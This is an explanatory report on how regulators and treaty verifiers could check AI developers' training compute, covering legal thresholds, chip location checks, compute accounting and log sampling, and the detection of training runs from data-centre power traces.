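The developer counts the compute and reports the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify that total or to confirm that the developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

A regulator with access to the model's files could count its parameters directly. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm because the evidence is in the developer's own records. Chip records have the same weakness, since a developer could leave some chips out. A thorough check would need records of all the developer's computing, and perhaps power readings to compare with them.

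The European Commission has the legal powers to begin such checks, but its first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, were about other subjects. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety and security, and another on copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission can also prescribe how developers measure a model's compute and energy use. Technical standards may take longer, since the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

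### Contesting the presumption

A developer whose model is above the EU threshold can argue that the model should not count as presenting systemic risk. The most direct argument is that it is less capable than the most advanced models. Benchmark results can support this, as can forecasts if training has not finished. Safeguards do not help at this stage, because the Commission considers that a model which needs them still presents a systemic risk. The Commission counts them towards the later duty to reduce that risk.

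The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption is harder to rebut for a model trained with 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP than for one trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But it compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. As those improve, developers will find it easier to rebut the presumption for a new model trained with 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

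Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The duties apply in the meantime, so submitting a weak case does not delay them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. California and New York make the threshold part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer there can dispute the count but cannot avoid the definition by showing that its model is weak.

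### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Critics object that operation counts are a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open models of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By the 6*ND* formula, training Meta's model took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than ten times as much as training V3. The EU threshold would cover Meta's model but not V3, which reportedly performs better.

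The count also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions, although many models perform better with more time on a problem. A specialised model can be dangerous well below the general thresholds, which is why the 2023 order set a lower one for biology.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date, but critics disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it periodically.

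Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer could match the example model with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in under three years. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as those models grow. New York defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The existence of larger models does not make a given model less able to cause that much harm, so New York has a stronger reason to lower its threshold over time.

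The main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Capability tests need a trained model, so by the time they can show that a model is dangerous, it already exists and someone could steal it. Large training runs also need a lot of chips and power, which makes them easier to detect than a new algorithm. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one for now, partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

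This is a good argument for using a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, especially in the EU, where the developer of a harmless model can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. It is a weaker argument for a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size. Developers would then have a much stronger reason to stay below the limit by using distillation or more efficient methods, and a treaty based on compute alone would not cover the powerful models that resulted.

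## How can a verifier check where chips are and what they were used for?

A developer's count of training operations leaves out those run on chips the developer has not disclosed, so a verifier has to know where the chips are before it can check what they did.

### Measuring distance by delay

A quick reply from a chip shows that it is close to the server that contacted it. The server sends a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server checks the signature and times the round trip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. No signal outruns light, which travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), so

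maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in ms / 2.

A 1 ms round trip means the chip is within 150 km of the server. The true distance is normally shorter because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables seldom run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. The verifier cannot safely subtract these delays if the operator is its only source for them.

A loose bound on distance can still show that a chip is outside a prohibited country. Suppose a rule prohibits keeping chips in China and the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 ms. A chip that replies within 10 ms is within 1,500 km, which rules out Hainan and the mainland. The same server could not show that a chip was in Singapore rather than Malaysia, because even the 150 km circle includes parts of both. El Español's *A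 la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a system that uses several reference servers around the world and places a chip where their circles overlap.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far from the server, because a nearby chip might take 15 ms to answer over a congested network. A chip that does not answer may be broken or switched off. The parties therefore need a rule for how many late or missing replies should lead to a visit.

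A fast reply proves only that the key is nearby. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They also say the check might reveal only a chip's general location, which they see as an advantage for the operator.

The low-tech alternative is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments granted access. Both approaches depend on following chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and many smaller sites may be able to train a model together.

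### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

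Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft Chip Security Act: inspections, company attestations and location signals. The act therefore does not require measuring delays. An attestation is only a declaration, so the strength of the checks depends largely on which option the department chooses. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version gives the department up to a year to impose a mechanism, and objects that it mentions "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The wording would still let the department choose unpredictable dates.

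Nvidia's trade association told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, found in September that location signals were the cheapest option.

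Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already do part of this. It runs on a customer's servers and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official who said, before the software's release, that it could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that on the two newest generations of chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine.

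On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By the earlier rule of thumb, a single 100 MW site holds about that many. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not given a start date for the requirement, said exactly how audits will verify location, or announced penalties for refusing.

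A foreign government may not want to rely on Nvidia's servers. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. The location software does not automatically give Nvidia every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Under a treaty, the parties would have to agree on who runs the servers and who sees the results.

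A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without importing anything. A US rule in force since 19 November covers this separately. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second each, 760 chips would take about a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rule treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation.

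### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once the verifier has a register of each chip's identity, owner and site, it can ask the operator to account for the chips' time. The operator logs every job and the GPU-hours it used, where one GPU-hour is one chip running or reserved for an hour. The GPU-hours used by jobs plus the idle GPU-hours should equal the total available.

An operator with 20,000 registered chips has 43.2 million GPU-hours to account for over 90 days. If the verifier is satisfied with 41 million of them, 2.2 million remain. At the same speed as before, those hours are enough for about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so they could not contain a training run of 10<sup>25</sup>. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the data centre argues that too few unverified chip-hours are left for a violation. The argument is weaker when an operator has many sites. Ten sites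 with the same gap would have 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations unaccounted for in total, so the verifier has to add up the gaps across sites as well as the jobs.

The totals in a log can add up even when its descriptions of the jobs are false. The main remedy is re-execution, for which Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Under Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's parameters, and the developer would keep the data and code used in training. The verifier could then start from one saved copy, repeat a short stretch of the training rather than the whole 90 days, and check whether the result matched the next copy.

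Re-execution also needs a rule about measurement error. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then produces slightly different results. The parties can require software that fixes the order or agree how large a difference to accept. They also need to repeat the work in a data centre secure enough that neither side fears leaks or tampering, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

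### How many entries should the verifier check?

If a share *f* of the log entries is false and the verifier checks *n* entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table applies this to a log of one million entries, assuming that a check always exposes a false one.

| Entries checked | 1% of entries false | 0.1% of entries false |
|---|---|---|
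| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the verifier needs about 3 / *f* checks. This number hardly depends on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample. If the 41 million GPU-hours were spread evenly over the million entries, repeating the work in 300 of them would take about 12,300 GPU-hours, or 0.03 per cent of the original work.

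In practice the entries will vary widely in size, and the one that matters may be a single huge training run. A sample that gives every entry an equal chance would almost certainly miss it. The verifier should instead choose entries with probability proportional to their GPU-hours. A false entry that used 2 per cent of the computing would then have a 95 per cent chance of being picked at least once in about 150 draws, and the verifier could rerun a short part of it.

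If rounding differences make 1 per cent of honest entries fail, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms, so the verifier should rerun any check that fails. The sample is evidence only if the operator finalises the log before learning which entries the verifier will choose.

### A public account of AI companies' computing

Sampling can establish that a job ran as described, but some proposed rules depend on what the job was for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests slowing the development of more capable AI by requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

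In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a way to report such shares. Each company would keep a database of every computing job it runs, with the job's GPU-hours, chip type and time. Entries for research jobs would also identify the owner, code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. Entries for customer work would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training.

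The company would then convert its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. The conversion can change the shares a lot. If a company uses 10,000 H100s for customers and 10,000 newer chips for research, and counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, research takes 71 per cent of the computing. If it instead uses the ratio for a lower-precision format, in which the new chip is five times as fast, the share rises to 83 per cent. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios. Readers could then see which ratios a company chose, but this would not settle which ratio is right.

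Next, AI tools and human reviewers would classify the jobs, and the company would estimate how much of its computing stood idle. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result for a company under no pressure to slow down:

| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
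| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities account for 66 per cent when the customer work that feeds into training is included. In a companion example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities account for 20 per cent and customers for 51 per cent. Both sets of figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

The company would publish its shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe around 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, where a mislabelled capabilities project would appear, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. A project using 5 per cent of all those projects' computing would have a 79 per cent chance of appearing in any one report. For a project using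 1 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent in one report and 84 per cent over six.

A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want false statements to carry legal penalties. They would start by putting the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with stronger penalties. They accept that executives might still lie, or that their staff might mislead them, but they expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to check them more carefully.

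Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, the audit could easily distinguish the 66 per cent company from the 20 per cent one, but it would be of little use for enforcing the AI Futures Project's split, which allows only 5 per cent for capabilities research.

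### What counts as capabilities research?

No instrument can measure the purpose of a job. If a company trains a model to find flaws in software, it may use the model to protect its own systems, but the training also makes the model better at programming. The company could label the job as security work or as capability development, and the GPU-hours would be the same.

Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, to include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This covers experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains through work classified as something else. That aim is sensible, but an auditor would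 have to predict what a piece of research will lead to, which even the researchers may not know.

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from research that improves models, because companies know more about their own research than regulators do and most research probably mixes the two. It proposes counting work towards the safety minimum only if the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety computing to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

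Companies may keep their best models and code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some redactions, and start with a minimum of about 5 per cent before raising it. Another of its options restricts which models may help with AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A training date is easier to check than a purpose, but auditors would still have to decide which uses count as AI research.

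Anthropic has published figures showing that safety work took 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In Dean and Larsen's first example, the comparable share is 4 out of 68, also about 6 per cent. The match may mean little, because Anthropic's category includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, and some of that work could count as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's broader definition. Anthropic's figure also covers only one week, which may not represent the whole year.

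The total amount of computing can be as contentious as how it is categorised. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which estimates the computing of leading AI developers from outside, tries to exclude Google's and Meta's ordinary business uses, such as recommending advertisements, but says the distinction is not always clear. If a company could move 10 per cent of its computing out of the total, a 20 per cent capabilities share could become about 22 per cent without any change in the research.

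AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors focus on the jobs using the most computing and examine whether they are capabilities research. Inspectors could argue about a few dozen large jobs individually, but they would need automatic classification for a million small ones.

### Checking the log without reading it

A log detailed enough to audit contains trade secrets and customers' data. Some customers also have agreements that the AI company will not keep their prompts and answers. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, log entries for these customers would omit the transcript, so the auditor would have to rely on details such as the account, the model and the number of tokens.

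Hashing a cluster's traffic, as described earlier, makes later changes to the recorded data detectable without giving the verifier the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes doing this with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, on every wire between the cluster and the outside world. Under the scheme in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator would keep the data and give the verifier only signed hashes. The verifier would later pick some of these at random, and the operator would have to enter the matching data into a secure evaluation environment.

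The environment reveals only a report in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. For example, the report might confirm that a batch of answers came from the declared model without disclosing the questions. To protect the data, the design cuts the environment off from outside networks and wipes its memory. It also repeats the calculations on several kinds of trusted hardware, so that the result does not depend on one manufacturer.

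Taps record what enters and leaves a cluster, but not the calculations inside it. The verifier still needs re-execution to test whether the declared work explains the traffic, and compute accounting to test whether it explains the chips' time.

Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to anything outside it. Answers to users are short pieces of text, while chips training a model together must exchange huge numbers of adjustments to its parameters. For a model with 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, one full set of adjustments at 2 bytes each is a terabyte. A link carrying a megabyte per second could deliver about 250,000 tokens every second, but would take nearly 12 days to send that terabyte. A group of 128 chips working alone could perform only about 1.6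 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year at the speed used above. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes, and the verifier would not have to see any code. Advances in training across distant sites could weaken the limit, so the parties would have to review it.

Much of the other hardware is less mature. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. One of the more promising was a secure processor, added to an existing AI chip, that could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They thought one version might take less than two years to design and test. Some narrower checks are closer to use. Participants in a workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running, which would let an auditor confirm that a company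 was serving the same model that outsiders had tested.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to install add-on devices beside live workloads on 16 H100 chips. The company intends to have specialists attack the system and to publish both failures and successes. A 16-chip trial can expose flaws in the devices but cannot show whether taps and logs would stay complete for months at a 100,000-chip site.

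## Can a power meter tell training from other work?

Logs, network taps and secure processors all require considerable access to the operator's equipment, whereas a verifier can clamp a power meter around a supply cable. The power drawn by training tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm from second to second, although an hourly average does not show what the chips were doing. Three studies from 2026 tested whether patterns like this rhythm can be used to identify training.

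### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run divides each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the model's parameters should change to suit its share, then the chips exchange and combine these adjustments before starting the next batch. They draw close to full power while calculating and much less while exchanging results. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the chips' demand also falls together when they all wait for a checkpoint, a copy of the model, to be saved.

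One round of calculation and exchange, called an iteration, often takes about a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle to study its effects on the grid. In the model, calculation fills 55 to 80 per cent of each iteration, and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. If 80 MW of chips trained together, the site's load would therefore swing by about 24 MW about once a second.

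Any power trace can be broken down into regular waves of different frequencies, and its power spectrum shows how strong each wave is. A rhythm that repeats once a second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 hertz (Hz). Inference normally has no strong line, because the servers keep adding new requests and dropping finished ones, which spreads the fluctuations over many frequencies.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert about these swings in May 2026. NERC named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to make the grid oscillate.

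### Measurements at the chip

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of the counters that Nvidia builds into its chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of GPU. They then built a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings from a run that was not in its training data, the classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate at telling whether the chip was training.

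The changes in the readings over time are important because the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic alone would have caused many false alarms. That ratio was in the range typical of training in 101 of 286 non-training set-ups. After learning from eight of the nine GPU models, the classifier was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on undisguised work on the ninth.

Even with 98.2 per cent accuracy, the classifier would raise many false alarms in continuous monitoring. It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of non-training cases as training, so a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 alarms a day if the verifier tested it every 30 seconds. Training made up 62 per cent of the runs in the study. At a site where it made up 1 per cent of the windows tested, about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

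The result also assumes that the operator cannot falsify the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by measuring current outside the chip, with a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. A classifier labelled the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

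The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic speed does, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no such step. A much slower meter could also work, since accuracy was still almost 95 per cent at about 38,000 readings a second.

Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier. Gargiulo and Kulp chose settings that put at least one complete update in every training recording, whereas a large training run may go more than five seconds between updates. Their inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the generation of answers one token at a time. The method would also be expensive to deploy, because a site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes.

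Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead studied a single meter on a whole facility's power supply. They had no recordings from such a meter, so they simulated some.

| | Counters on the chip | Probe on the chip's power cables | Meter on the facility's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,404 runs on up to 8 chips | 930 recordings of one chip | Simulated traces |
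| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 |
| Length of each test | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Result | 98.2% classified correctly | 97% classified correctly | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Who controls the instrument | Operator | Verifier | Verifier |

### Tracking a line that drifts

In the simulation, one main job has 90 per cent of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is either training or inference, and the verifier has five minutes of readings to work out which. The small jobs add weak lines in both cases, so the verifier has to look for a strong one.

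The line also moves, because every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut the speed by tens of per cent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A line that starts at 1 Hz might be at 0.8 Hz a few minutes later, and a spectrum taken over five minutes would show a low, broad hump instead of a sharp peak. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches to follow drifting lines.

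They first make a spectrogram, a series of spectra that shows how the frequencies change over time. They subtract the average power, cut the five minutes into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and calculate a spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins in the range they search, 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.

They then convert the spectrogram into a contrast map by dividing the power in each bin by the median of the frame's 23 bins and taking the natural logarithm. A bin with the median power has a contrast of 0, and a bin with 20 times the median has a contrast of 3.0. Because each frame has its own median, a gradual rise in the site's total load does not look like a line.

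Next they find the path across the map with the highest score, using one bin in each frame. The score is the total contrast of the bins on the path, minus 1 for each bin the path moves up or down between frames. If the line moves up by one bin, and the contrast is 3.0 in the new bin and 0.5 in the old one, following the line adds 2.5 more than staying put and subtracts 1, so the path that follows it scores 1.5 higher. Noise also produces high-contrast bins, but they are scattered. A path that jumped five bins to reach a contrast of 3.0 would lose 5 points, which is more than it would gain.

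There are 23<sup>36</sup>, or about 10<sup>49</sup>, possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It goes through the frames in order and keeps only the best path so far to each bin, since a worse path to the same bin would still be worse after the same later steps. This takes about 18,500 comparisons.

The score of the best path is

*V* = (sum of contrasts − number of bins moved) / number of frames.

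If a path has an average contrast of 2.5 and moves nine bins over the 36 frames, its score is 2.5 − 9/36 = 2.25.

The best path through pure noise still usually scores above zero. To set the threshold, Kimpson and colleagues scored simulated traces in which the main job was inference, and chose the value that only 1 per cent of them exceeded, about 0.91. One inference trace they show in detail scored 0.73, so it would not raise an alarm.

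The tracker detected all 200 simulated training runs, both when the line was steady and when it typically wandered by 0.4 Hz. With a drift of 1.5 Hz, the largest in the simulation, it detected 96 per cent. A standard test for a fixed peak detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady line, but only 59 per cent with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23 per cent with a drift of 0.4 Hz. An idealised test that used the average spectrum of each type of simulated trace detected every run, so an algorithm better than the tracker could gain little on these data.

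The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The threshold misclassified 2 of 200 non-training traces as training, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.3 and 3.6 per cent.

### The minimum meter

A fairly ordinary meter is enough for this method, as long as it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

Averaging power readings over a full training iteration hides the cycle of high and low power. If an iteration takes one second and each reading is a one-second average, every reading covers exactly one cycle, so all the readings are the same. In the simulation, one-second averages reduced detection to 32 per cent, while half-second averages kept it at 94 per cent.

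Taking only one reading a second reduced detection to 33 per cent. With two, detection was close to 100 per cent, even though that rate can only represent frequencies up to 1 Hz correctly. Faster lines appear at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker can still find them. A line at 1.3 Hz, for example, shows up at 0.7 Hz. A meter that filters out such false lines would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. An agreement that specified only "two readings a second" might therefore allow a meter that filtered out these lines and missed the faster half of the simulated training runs.

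The equipment between the chips and the meter must also pass the rhythm. When it strongly suppressed frequencies between 1.0 and 1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63 per cent. Operators may have good reasons to install equipment that smooths their load, such as a utility's limits on variation. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reports that Southern Company, a US utility, limits variations at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW, measured in bands 0.1 Hz wide. The 24 MW swing in the earlier example would probably exceed that limit. At a site with smoothing equipment, the verifier should put its meter between that equipment and the chips.

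Many grid companies already have suitable instruments, although hourly billing records are no help here. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current at precisely synchronised times, typically report 30 or 60 times a second. According to NASPI, an industry group for this technology, grid companies have widely deployed them to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 Hz. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from a US government laboratory, calls them highly effective for low-frequency oscillations. A grid company's instrument would also be independent of the data centre, although Cheerla notes that a recorder at the grid connection cannot always show why a load changed.

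### From five-minute windows to a whole day

A day has 288 five-minute windows. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window, a site that never trains anything would set off about three false alarms a day, and 1,000 such sites would set off about 2,900. The verifier therefore needs to combine evidence from multiple windows before raising an alarm.

Kimpson and colleagues do this by turning each window's score into a factor that measures the strength of the evidence. They compare the score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a main training run. If *p* is the share of those windows that scored at least as high, counting the new window as one of them, then

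factor = 1 / (2√*p*).

| Share of innocent windows scoring at least as high | Factor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 0.02% (the new window beats all 5,000) | 35 |

The verifier multiplies the factors together as each window arrives and raises an alarm if the product ever exceeds 1,000. Two windows in a row that each score above all 5,000 innocent ones would be enough, because each contributes a factor of 35 and 35 × 35 is about 1,200. An obvious training run could trigger the alarm within ten minutes.

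The threshold of 1,000 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1 per cent for the whole period of observation. For an innocent site, the factors average 1, so multiplying them is like repeatedly staking all of one's money on fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. The verifier can therefore check the result as often as it likes without pushing the risk of a false alarm above that limit. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the test raised three alarms, or 0.15 per cent, which is consistent with the target.

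The verifier would have to restart the test regularly, because most innocent windows have a factor below 1 and the product shrinks during quiet periods. After an innocent day without a restart, even an obvious training run would take about an hour and a half to trigger the alarm. With daily restarts, 1,000 innocent sites would together produce about one false alarm a day, and each site would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

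Training can be hidden from a power meter, but hiding it takes more compute. The most effective concealment that Kimpson and colleagues tested required 93 per cent more compute to train a small model to the same standard, and the test still detected 87 per cent of these runs within a day.

The 0.1 per cent guarantee also assumes that a false alarm in one window does not make a false alarm in the next more likely. If a machine at the site that is not used for training draws power in a regular cycle, it may raise the score in every window, and multiplying the factors would make a single repeated error look like overwhelming evidence.

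### What does a detection establish?

A detection shows that something at the site is drawing power on a regular schedule like that of training, but not that anyone is training a model.

Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated this with three more elaborate classifiers, which separated simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then tried the classifiers on five loads that were not training:

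- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts
- a non-AI program that alternates between heavy and light work
- the power controller on a chip, which can make its power rise and fall
- a program that calculates adjustments to a model's parameters but never applies them
- a program that goes through every step of training and then discards the result.

Each classifier flagged all five in at least 97 per cent of traces. No analysis of the power trace, even with faster readings, could tell the last program from real training, because it does the same work at the same times.

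Ordinary operations can also produce a rhythm in power use. This may happen when servers that only process prompts are busy, or when a company runs a large batch of test questions through a finished model. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* also lists chillers and pumps that switch on and off together, and control systems that keep a site below a power limit. Both can vary the load at frequencies between 0.1 and 1 Hz.

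In Virginia, the utility Dominion noticed power swings after outages and at first took them for a grid stability problem. Cheerla recounts that about a year of recordings showed the cause was data-centre load cycling at roughly 0.4 Hz. A spectral line at that frequency could come from training, but Kimpson and colleagues measured one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a single A100 chip and traced it to the chip's power controller.

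Lines from chip controllers should matter less at a large site. The controllers work independently, so their swings partly cancel out, and their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips. If each of 100,000 chips swings by 10 watts, independent controllers produce a combined swing of about 3 kW. The same swings in step, as in training, would add up to 1 MW. The swings would also not cancel if a control system adjusted every chip at once.

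A verifier could keep a list of lines with known harmless causes at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors. Making the list would require access to the site's hardware, and the verifier would be less likely to notice training at the listed frequencies. For any other line, the natural next step is to ask the operator which job caused it, then check the answer against the job logs or by re-running the job.

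Some sites may also be allowed to fine-tune models or carry out small training runs, which produce lines too. The verifier would then have to estimate how much work the job behind a line had done, which the tracker does not measure.

### Simulated traces and real sites

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that no published study had quantified false-positive rates for detecting training from power. Rahman and Tajdari have since measured one, but for a classifier that uses several on-chip counters as well as power. Kimpson and colleagues chose the threshold in their simulation to produce a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and the rate at a real site could be much higher if real inference differs from their model.

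The training half of the simulation has better support than the inference half because it uses Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements. However, Ko and Zhu could compare the model with real sites only in general terms, because data on whole facilities are proprietary. The lack of data affects other simulations too. In a review of 160 documents on the electrical behaviour of data centres, Cheerla found that almost all simulations of such oscillations used synthetic load profiles or ones derived from computing records.

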